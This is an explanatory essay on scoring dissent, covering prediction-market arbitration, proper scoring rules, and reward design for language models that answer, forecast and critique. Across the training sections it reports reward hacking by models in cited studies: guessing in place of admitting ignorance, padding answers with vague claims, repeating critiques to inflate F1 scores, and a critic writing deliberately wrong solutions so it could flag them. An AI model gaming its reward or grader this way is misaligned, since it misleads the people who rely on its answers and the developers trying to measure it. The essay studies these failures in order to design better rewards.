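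Some voters also have money on the result. Barron's randomly sampled 50 disputed markets and found that 36 (72%) had voters with live bets on the question. In every case they voted the way they had bet. The *Journal* found voters with a direct financial stake in only about one dispute in five, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The two findings may differ because they covered different periods or matched voters to bettors differently.

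Letting bettors vote on disputed answers gives those who lose little reason to trust a ruling. Voting the way one bet doesn't prove bad faith, since someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "yes" will both bet on it and vote for it. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. An organisation that rewards dissent can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by choosing judges who gain nothing from either answer and naming them before anyone makes a claim.

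### What a precise question can miss

Precise wording can cause a largely correct warning to be scored as wrong, even when the judges are honest. Most people would say that the January raid largely vindicated anyone who warned in 2025 that the United States would use force to remove Venezuela's government. But someone who had recorded that warning as a bet on Polymarket's invasion market would have lost.

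The AI claim has the same weakness. Companies might keep using AI because their competitors do, even if they gain very little from it. A contrarian who meant that AI would disappoint its buyers would then be right, even though the prediction about the survey would be wrong.

Asking several linked questions reduces this problem. Besides betting on an invasion of Venezuela, traders could bet on whether US forces would physically enter the country, with special forces counted but not intelligence agents. According to Accrue, that market resolved to "yes" for January because of the same raid. Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026) mentions another market, on whether Maduro would be in US custody by the end of January.

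Suppose the dissenter who gave the warning had answered three of these questions before the raid. The probabilities below are invented. The last column shows how much better or worse the dissenter's Brier score is than the consensus score.

| Question | Outcome | Consensus | Dissenter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will US forces enter Venezuela? | Yes | 8% | 30% | 0.36 better |
| Will Maduro be in US custody? | Yes | 5% | 25% | 0.34 better |
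| Will the US start an offensive to establish control? | No | 5% | 15% | 0.02 worse |

On the invasion question alone, the dissenter does slightly worse than everyone else. Across all three questions, they do about 0.68 points better, which is much closer to what most people would think they deserved. The questions also show which part of the warning was right.

One raid settled all three questions, so the two correct answers are closer to one success than two. A dissenter who could keep adding questions about the same raid could collect the reward ten times for a single insight. So when questions are linked, someone has to fix the list in advance and decide how much each question counts, and the dissenter has to accept the score for the whole list.

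Medical researchers have a similar rule for trials with several primary outcomes. If they name five, they can test each at the 1% significance level instead of the usual 5%, which keeps a useless drug's chance of passing at least one test at or below 5%.

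## Language models rewarded for answers that turn out right

Developers who train language models on maths problems or quiz questions also decide in advance what counts as correct, because they already know the answers. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This rewards being right whether or not anyone disagreed, so it isn't a vindication reward. But a wrong answer carries no penalty, so the reward favours long shots, just as a bug bounty does if it doesn't penalise bad reports.

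### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average. Guessing therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

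"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, while "I don't know" earns none. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true, but a grader looking for an exact date would have given it no credit either.

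Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know 600 of 1,000 answers, and a guess at any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. The model that says "I don't know" to the other 400 scores 60% and makes no mistakes. The model that guesses makes 360 mistakes on average but ranks higher, because it scores 64%. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that extra tests for hallucination would help much while developers still compete on the main tests.

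They propose to change how the main tests are marked. Each question would state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. This is the earlier break-even formula with $R=1$ and $c=t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but by its own formula that penalty sets a threshold of 67%.)

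Stating the threshold matters because a cautious model does best under a heavy penalty and a bold one under a light penalty, so developers who don't know the penalty have to guess which kind of model will score better. When the instructions state the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is above it. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking it the same questions at several thresholds.

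Kalai and colleagues argue for this change but offer no experiment showing that it makes models more honest. The rule also leaves out information that readers may need, because at a threshold of 50%, an answer with a 51% chance of being right looks the same as one with a 99% chance.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give its confidence as a number along with each answer. If the model states confidence $q$, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

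$$y-(q-y)^2.$$

The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward and the second subtracts the Brier score of the confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second part is zero when the model reports its real chance of being right, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining part, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer to make its confidence easier to judge.

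Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two kinds of question. One set contained 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of these, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The other set contained 15,000 maths problems. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, on questions like those used in training and on unfamiliar kinds.

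| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds | Calibration error on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 39 points | 47.8% | 45 points |
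| Maths: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points |
| Maths: calibration reward | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points |

After training on HotpotQA with a reward based only on whether its answers were right, the model was correct 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, which is consistent with reporting near-certainty every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward fixed most of this while reducing accuracy very little.

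The improvement comes mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model with right-or-wrong training to reflect on its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model with calibration training had an error of only 9 points even when told to skip that reflection. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers also worked well, with an error of 7 to 9 points on HotpotQA and 10 on maths, but it requires running two models.

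On unfamiliar questions, an error of 21 to 25 points is still large. The model's confidences on these questions were also inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the confidences often added up to more than 100%.

The calibration reward doesn't stop a model from guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right still earns slightly more than nothing, 0.01 on average, if the model labels it "10%". But readers who see that label can ignore the answer, which they could otherwise mistake for knowledge.

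### Why the penalty for confidence needs a limit

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it is a worse choice for the second term because a model that chooses its own answer can give one that is almost certainly wrong, state a confidence of almost zero, and be almost perfectly calibrated.

With a logarithmic penalty, a correct answer would earn $1+\ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right earns

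$$0.5+\ln 0.5\approx -0.19$$

on average, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. This is true for every answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 5 points shrinks the problem to answers below about 2%, but no fixed reward removes it entirely, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

The Brier score never subtracts more than 1 point. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0, while an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, which is never lower. Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scores also keep deliberately wrong answers from earning more than honest attempts, provided the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

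A reward for calibration alone has the same flaw, even under the Brier score. If a model gives an answer that has a 90% chance of being right and reports 90% confidence, its expected penalty is 0.09. It can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods based only on calibration could teach larger models to give such wrong answers.

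### Forecasting models trained on real events

A forecasting model can't use this trick if someone else has written the question, because it only gives a probability. Developers can therefore use the logarithmic score as the whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did so with Qwen3-32B in *Future-as-Label*. They generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news articles and showed the model only information available before a cut-off date. A separate model looked up what had happened.

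They tested the trained model on 293 questions people had written for Metaculus and 500 more generated from later news. On the Metaculus questions, the untrained model's Brier score was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Training improved this to 0.179 and cut the calibration error from 22 points to 10. On the generated questions, the Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198 and the calibration error fell from 17 points to 6. The trained model also beat an untrained one seven times its size on both sets.

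Those events had already happened by the time of training, but *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that hadn't. Every evening, three small open models searched the web and gave probabilities for 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The system stored the answers, looked up the outcomes the following evening and used the negative Brier score as the reward. After eight days, Han and colleagues tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with each day of training.

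The models could look up prediction market odds, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and copy a consensus. Han and colleagues acknowledge that market odds can be a substantial advantage but didn't measure how much the odds helped.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe AlphaBet, which trains a model to search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with the negative Brier score as the main reward, and tested it on events from March to May 2026. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so the Brier scores below sum the squared errors over all options and aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

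| Test set | Accuracy before and after | Brier score before and after | Brier score for equal odds on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo (230 events) | 41.6% and 50.5% | 0.731 and 0.626 | 0.771 |
| FutureX (343 events) | 51.3% and 57.9% | 0.612 and 0.528 | 0.680 |

To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave one version of the model the articles that the other had found. When both versions read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. When the same version read both sets of articles, its score was only 0.01 to 0.02 better with the set the trained model had found. So the model had mostly learned to turn evidence into probabilities, and had become only slightly better at finding evidence.

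All these rewards are proper scores, and in theory any strictly proper score should lead to the same honest forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this with five of them in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, changing only the reward, and tested each version on another 965. Tetlock, who ran the study of political experts, is a co-author of the paper.

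| Reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 11.0 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 5.7 points |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 5.4 points |
| More weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | −0.522 | 4.5 points |
| More weight near 50% | 0.173 | −0.554 | 9.5 points |

The rule that gives most weight to probabilities near 50% did worst, probably because it barely distinguishes between small ones. A proper score can still give a model very little to learn from. If an event has a 3% chance of happening, reporting 10% adds 0.0049 to the average penalty under the Brier score, the same as reporting 57% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds almost four times as much as the second. This is some reason to prefer the logarithmic score if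 a model needs to distinguish a dissent with a 3% chance of being right from one with a 10% chance.

But the evidence for that preference is thin. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

Forecasting models can also earn a better score without reasoning well. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of a simple reward structure. In the comparison of five rewards, only 28.5% of the test events happened. A model that knew only this figure could give it as the probability of every event and get a Brier score of 0.204, not far behind the untrained model's 0.186. The trained versions gave more low probabilities than the untrained one, so part of what they learned may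 simply be that most events in such questions don't happen. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't help anyone find the rare event that the majority has missed.

### Drift towards 0 and 100%

Training on outcomes can also push probabilities to extremes. The forecasting models above all learned through versions of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model answers a question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage (its score minus the group's average) by the spread of scores in the group, and this division causes the extreme probabilities.

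Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model says 5% in one answer and 15% in another. If the event doesn't happen, the lower answer has the better Brier score by 0.02. If it does happen, the higher answer's score is better by 0.18. The second gap is nine times as large but occurs a ninth as often, so the two answers score equally well on average, as they should when the true probability is halfway between them.

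Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equal. Training then favours the lower answer nine times out of ten. Ye and colleagues show that with large groups, the model is in effect learning to report

$$\frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1+(1-p)/\sigma_0},$$

where $p$ is the real probability, $\sigma_1$ is the spread of scores if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ is the spread if it doesn't. (This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.) In the example, $\sigma_1$ is 0.09 and $\sigma_0$ is 0.01, so the formula gives about 1.2%. Once the answers have moved down towards 1.2%, the same calculation gives a still lower target, and the forecasts slide towards zero. Forecasts for events with a better than even chance slide towards 100%.

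As with economists scored only after a crash, the weight on the score depends on the outcome, so the score stops being proper.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using first the Brier score and then the logarithmic score as the reward. With the division, both scores became steadily worse than without it, and the model's probabilities became too extreme. Its accuracy hardly changed, because 10% and 1% both count as a "no", so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

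Later work has removed this cause of overconfidence. AlphaBet, *Future-as-Label* and the comparison of five rewards all subtract the group's average without dividing by the spread. Overconfidence can still arise in other ways. Ye and colleagues' proof covers only a single step of training on fixed evidence, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished model is well calibrated. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), still lists calibration under changing conditions as an unsolved problem.

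Hanson's rule rewards a forecaster with their score minus the consensus score. Training a language model on that difference would be identical to training it on the plain score, because the consensus score is the same for every answer in the group and cancels out when the method subtracts the group's average. The two would differ if developers rewarded improvements on the consensus but ignored losses, and the model would then be rewarded for exaggerating again.

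AlphaBet's disagreements with the crowd were unprofitable on average, even after training. Ye and colleagues compared the model's logarithmic score with that of the crowd's probabilities on Forecast-Dojo. If the model had replaced those probabilities with its own under Hanson's rule, it would have lost about 0.73 points per forecast before training and 0.40 afterwards. Rewarding the model only for its successful disagreements would have hidden this loss. The crowd did have an advantage, because it could use any information while the model could read only an archive of news articles.

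### Accurate answers with less in them

A long answer contains many claims, so developers often measure its factual precision, the share of those claims that are true. A model can raise its precision by leaving out doubtful claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments that rewarded precision. In one example, a model asked who Leon Wildes was gave an answer that was nearly all true but contained little about him. The model wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and listed facts about immigration law.

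This closely resembles strategic vagueness, because the model replaces a risky answer to the question with safe statements about something else. A grader who counts the share of true statements encourages a model to be less specific. The birthday example shows the opposite fault, since a grader who accepts only an exact date encourages a model to be more specific than its knowledge allows.

Chen and colleagues use a slightly adjusted measure of precision, $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of true claims and $T$ the total. If the model adds a claim with probability $p$ of being true, the measure changes on average by

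$$\frac{1}{T+2}\left(p-\frac{F}{T+1}\right).$$

So an extra claim is worth making only if its probability of being true is higher than the measure's current value. For an answer with 30 true claims out of 40, the threshold is about 73%, so a useful fact with a 70% chance of being true stays out. The threshold rises as the answer becomes more accurate.

Chen and colleagues added two terms to correct this. Their full reward is

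$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B.$$

The second term rewards having more true claims. In the third, $B$ is 1 if another language model rates the answer above the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much each term counts. With $\lambda=0.1$, the threshold for an extra claim in the example drops from 73% to about 65%.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained with different combinations, and the results were averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a stronger model, GPT-4o, preferred the new answer to the original model's.

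| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail term | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large detail term | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, rewarding precision alone didn't reduce the number of true claims. The adjustment to precision may be part of the reason, since an answer with one true claim scores only 0.5 and one with 50 scores 0.98. But the win rate fell below 50%, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding the reward for detail made this worse, because the model included even more true but general statements, which raised both its precision and its number of claims.

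The model's answers did lose detail at an earlier stage of the project. Before any reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision. Its precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

The quality term brought the win rate back above 50%, except when the detail term was large. Another method, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question. It also rewards general quality and penalizes overlong or repetitive answers. Both methods rely on a model to identify good answers. Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results, and they warn that a model trained against one automatic fact-checker may adapt to that checker's quirks.

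### Outcomes that take years

A fact-checker can mark an answer within seconds, but a forecast can't be marked until the outcome is known. One day was often too short for FutureWorld. Over five days, an average of about 36% of its questions had no available answer at the scheduled time, because the source hadn't published one or the event had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded those questions, which wastes the forecasts and could leave a model with little practice on events that tend to run late.

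Developers can't wait for the outcome of a question about the next decade before training a model. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes rewarding each forecast by comparing it with a later one. It is aimed at a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon. If developers had always graded such a model's long-range forecasts on how convincing they sounded, it might write impressive arguments instead of trying to be accurate.

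For an election on 7 November, the model forecasts the result on 7 October. On 7 September, it forecasts what its October forecast will be, and on 7 August, what its September forecast will be. Developers reward each forecast a month later for how close it came, comparing only the October forecast with the election result.

This works in theory because an honest forecaster can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Suppose a candidate has a 40% chance of winning in August, and new polls will either raise this to 60% or lower it to 20% by September, with equal probability. The average September forecast is 40%, so predicting 40% in August gives the best expected squared-error score. Luck also affects the reward less. An honest August forecast is 20 points away from the September one whatever the polls show, but either 40 or 60 points away from the election result.

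The method resembles temporal-difference learning, an established technique in which a program adjusts its estimate of a situation towards its estimate of the next one. Arun puts more emphasis on incentives. If the model understands the arrangement and believes developers will carry it out, it may forecast honestly even before training. The post reports no experiment.

A bias can build up along the chain if each forecast allows for the bias in the next. Suppose the model likes to give optimistic numbers and expects its later versions to do the same. Let $m$ be the forecast it expects next month and $b$ the strength of its preference for high numbers. Under the Brier score, it chooses the forecast $q$ that maximizes

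$$-(q-m)^2+bq,$$

which is $q=m+b/2$. Every link adds the same amount. If that amount is 3 percentage points and the true chance is 40%, the October forecast will be 43%, the September one 46% and the August one 49%. A chain of 12 monthly forecasts would start at 76%.

Under the logarithmic score, the bias grows exponentially while the probabilities are small. With $b=0.1$, each link raises a small probability by roughly a tenth of its current value, so 12 links raise a 3% risk to about 10%. A lack of skill does less damage. If the model can't predict elections well, Arun expects that weakness to affect the forecast once, however long the chain is.

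Training should correct a bias that builds up in this way, because each forecast will tend to be higher than the next and lose reward for it. But a small bias is hard to detect. If forecasts typically move by 20 points a month, it would take about 180 independent chains for an average gap of 3 points to be twice its typical random error. The last forecast in each chain also has to be checked against the real outcome. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for any number, as long as its later versions gave the same one.

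Recursive forecasting may also discourage dissent before the outcome is known. Suppose the model correctly believes in August that the candidate has a 70% chance of winning, but expects its September version to be misled by bad polls and say 40%. It gets more reward for predicting 40%. Arun replies that the September version has its own reason to avoid a mistake the August version can foresee. That holds only if the September version is at least as good at spotting the mistake.

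## AI critics rewarded for finding flaws

A forecast can take years to resolve, but people can often check within minutes whether an answer, a program or a paper contains a particular mistake. Developers can therefore train critics, which are models that look for flaws in finished work. A critic is the closest AI counterpart to a paid dissenter because it reports flaws in work that someone has accepted, and its score depends on whether others confirm them.

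The critics in MADA-RL, described earlier, gave one answer to each maths problem. A critic that writes a list of flaws can also include long-shot or vague claims. A person or another model, rather than an event, then confirms the flaws, so the critic only has to convince that checker.

### Two critics of the same paper

Suppose two critics read a paper with 10 real flaws. The selective critic makes 5 claims, 4 of them correct. The prolific critic makes 40 claims, 8 of them correct.

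| Score | Selective critic | Prolific critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4 | 8 |
| Precision (share of claims that are correct) | 80% | 20% |
| Recall (share of real flaws caught) | 40% | 80% |
| Hits minus 0.1 per false claim | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Hits minus 0.25 per false claim | 3.75 | 0 |
| Hits minus 1 per false claim | 3 | −24 |

The prolific critic scores twice as high as the selective critic if only hits count. The selective critic has much higher precision, but a critic could raise its precision by leaving out doubtful claims, as the models in the last section did.

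If each false claim subtracts $k$ points, the selective critic scores $4-k$ and the prolific one $8-32k$. The selective critic scores higher when $k$ is above $4/31$, or about 0.13. If dismissing a false claim takes half an hour and finding a real flaw saves four hours, $k$ is 0.125 and the two critics score almost the same. As with the 3% warnings earlier, $k$ should be much smaller if a missed flaw could be disastrous.

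At $k=0.25$, the break-even chance is 20%, the same as the prolific critic's precision, so that critic scores zero.

### Rewarding a critic for recall

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge other models' answers. The model criticizes two answers to the same request, then picks the one it considers better. Developers usually reward only the pick, which a guess gets right half the time. When the models picked the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's criticisms were flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34%. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution for its structure, but said both were accurate when the one it rejected contained historical errors.

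Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for making the same criticisms as human reviewers. To choose a measure of this overlap, they labelled 49 model-written critiques as sound or unsound and checked which automatic measure matched their labels most often. With Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the comparison, recall of the human criticisms matched 46 of the 49 labels. A score that balances precision and recall, applied to the main criticisms only, matched 45. Asking Gemini directly whether a critique was sound matched 36.

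When they used recall as the training reward, the model learned to write an excessive number of critiques. Its reward rose while its results on benchmarks got worse. Wang and colleagues don't say how many critiques it wrote or how far the results fell. Still, this is a clear case of Goodhart's law, since the measure that had agreed best with human labels failed once a model trained on it. (Its lead over the balanced score was a single critique, so recall may not really have been the better measure.)

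They switched to the balanced score, known as F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A model earned a bonus if it picked the right answer and its critiques had an F1 above 0.5. This worked for a while, but with longer training the model began to repeat critiques. Its responses became very long, and its bonus rose while its picks got worse.

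Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition increased the reward, but the formula suggests a reason. Suppose human reviewers made two criticisms, and the model makes one of them and three wrong ones. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.33, so it gets no bonus. If it writes the correct criticism four times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 57% and F1 to 0.53, which is enough for the bonus. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scoring model to check first for repeated arguments, but they give no figures on how well this worked.

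The finished method helped. Averaged across seven test sets, a small model picked the right answer 61.6% of the time without the bonus for good critiques and 63.4% with it. (The paper gives 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The critiques also became less generic. The model trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a model rewarded only for its picks. It wrote "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

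But a correct criticism counts as false if no human reviewer made it, so the model earns more reward by matching the reviewers' criticisms than by finding flaws they missed.

### Choosing how readily a critic objects

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained models both to solve maths problems and to judge solutions. The model wrote several solutions to a problem, then several critiques of a solution, which the title calls "second-order rollout". Each critique ended with a verdict of right or wrong. A correct verdict normally earned a reward of 0.7, and an incorrect one earned nothing.

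In one variant, the critic earned 0.8 for correctly calling a solution wrong and 0.6 for correctly calling one right. A critic that calls a right solution wrong then gives up 0.6, which acts as a penalty for a false alarm. If it thinks the solution is wrong with probability $q$, it should object when

$$0.8q>0.6(1-q),$$

so whenever $q$ is above about 43%. Swapping the two rewards raises the threshold to 57%.

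The trained critics changed as this predicts. Yang and colleagues measure precision and recall for solutions the critic calls right, so the two terms must be reversed when the goal is to find flaws. When catching wrong solutions earned the larger reward, the critic accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones. When recognizing right solutions earned the larger reward, it accepted more of both. OpenAI had described a similar trade-off in 2024 for CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code, which could report more real bugs but would then also report more imaginary ones.

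The mix of training examples also matters. Early in training, only about 10% of the model's own solutions were right, so a critic that called every one wrong would have received an average reward of 0.63 without reading any. Yang and colleagues reduced that average to 0.35 by keeping one right and one wrong solution for each problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this balanced set judged 78.6% of test solutions correctly, compared with 74.9% when trained on a random sample of solutions.

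In one version of the training, the model was rewarded only for its critiques but judged solutions it had just written. It seemed to learn to write wrong solutions on purpose and then mark them all wrong. Giving it a fixed set of solutions to judge removed this opportunity. So did rewarding the solutions too, because a right solution earned a reward of 1, more than any verdict. A critic that can influence the work it judges may therefore create the flaws it is rewarded for finding.

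### AI and human reviewers on 600 papers

Maths problems have known answers, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a research paper. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built an approximate list for each of 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. They collected every flaw raised by any human or AI review, had a language model check each one against the paper, and merged duplicates. A valid flaw counts even if only one reviewer raised it, so this method credits the lone dissenter whom Wang and colleagues' reward would have marked down.

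They then measured how many of these flaws each kind of reviewer caught. Critical flaws include errors in method and faulty proofs, while minor ones include typos and poor formatting.

| Reviewer | Critical flaws caught | Minor flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
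| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2, an AI system that questions a paper exhaustively, caught about twice as many critical flaws as human reviews did. The model that checked the flaws rejected about 3.6% of those Reviewer2 raised, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer. A rejected flaw could be an invention, a misreading or an unreasonable demand. So although any one critic can catch more flaws by raising more false alarms, a better critic can catch more with fewer false alarms.

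Reviewer2's lead depends heavily on who does the checking. Phan and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 papers with three different models:

| Checking model | Reviewer2 | Human reviews | Reviewer2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 61.3% | 30.8% | 30.5 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 44.8% | 31.6% | 13.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42.5% | 37.4% | 5.1 points |

The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model that gave Reviewer2 its largest lead. Reviewer2 caught more critical flaws than human reviews according to all three models, but its lead could be anywhere from slight to very large.

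### Why a vague criticism is hard to reject

Phan and colleagues warn that the rates of 3.6% and 16.2% are minimums, because the checking model tended not to reject flaws, especially generic ones.

A specific false claim is easier to disprove than a vague one. Reviewer2 wrote that one paper didn't adequately explain how much computing its method needed compared with simpler ones, but the paper listed training times of 4,292 seconds for its own method and 5,443 for a standard alternative. CycleReviewer wrote that a method for improving the colours in photographs "might struggle with images exhibiting complex textures or patterns". Nothing in the paper could refute that, because almost any method fails on some images.

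Criticisms of what a paper leaves out have a similar advantage. Reviewer2 objected that another paper hadn't tested its method on problems with thousands of variables, and the checker accepted this. The objection may well help the authors, but no paper tests everything, so a critic can make any number of true objections like this without finding anything wrong.

Suppose the checker rejects 80% of unfounded specific claims but only 30% of unfounded generic ones, and the critic gains 1 point for an accepted claim and loses 1 for a rejected one. An unfounded specific claim then loses 0.6 points on average, while an unfounded generic one gains 0.4. The penalty has to exceed 2.3 points before unfounded generic claims lose points on average. With a penalty that high, the critic would also lose points on average by reporting a specific, well-founded suspicion that had less than a 70% chance of acceptance.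 A penalty for false alarms therefore works only as well as the checker can recognize them. If the checker is lenient, the penalty mostly encourages the critic to be vague, as it did for the analyst who predicted "serious instability".

Generic criticisms can also distort a list of flaws built from the reviews. Suppose a paper has ten confirmed flaws, of which an AI reviewer caught six and a human three. If the AI reviewer adds ten generic criticisms and the checker accepts them all, the list grows to 20 flaws. The AI reviewer's recall then rises from 60% to 80% and the human's drops from 30% to 15%, although neither has found anything new. *PRISM* shows some sign of this. When Phan and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with those of human experts, the results shifted in favour of human reviews, although Reviewer2 was still the best of the AI systems.

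None of this shows that AI reviewers have learned to be vague. *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) describes the opposite habit: a language model that has misread a paper writes a long, confident review full of made-up details, while a human who hasn't read it writes something short and evasive. Made-up details help checkers, who can compare them with the paper. But nobody trained these models to get criticisms past a checker. Such training would reward a model for leaving out the details that get its claims rejected.

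Yang and colleagues tried a reward that could discourage vague critiques. They gave each critique back to the model with the original solution and asked for a corrected solution. Critiques that marked the original as wrong received up to 0.7 more if the corrected solution was right. A model can use "the sign is wrong in the third line" to fix a solution more easily than "the reasoning lacks rigour". The extra reward improved both the solutions and the verdicts, but Yang and colleagues didn't separately test whether the critiques became more specific. The method needs problems with known answers, so it would be hard to use on research papers.

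### Tests that measure only recall

Many tests of AI reviewers don't penalize false alarms. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as reversed signs, false claims and faulty experiments in papers from eight fields. A reviewer got credit if it quoted the altered passage and explained the error. The best combination, the open-source system OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors. Reviewer3, a commercial system that lists only its most important comments, caught 26.5%.

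The planted errors can be used to measure how much a reviewer missed, but not how much it made up. If a reviewer criticizes an unaltered passage, the mistake may be real or imagined, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which without experts. On a test like this, an extra comment can raise a reviewer's score but never lower it.

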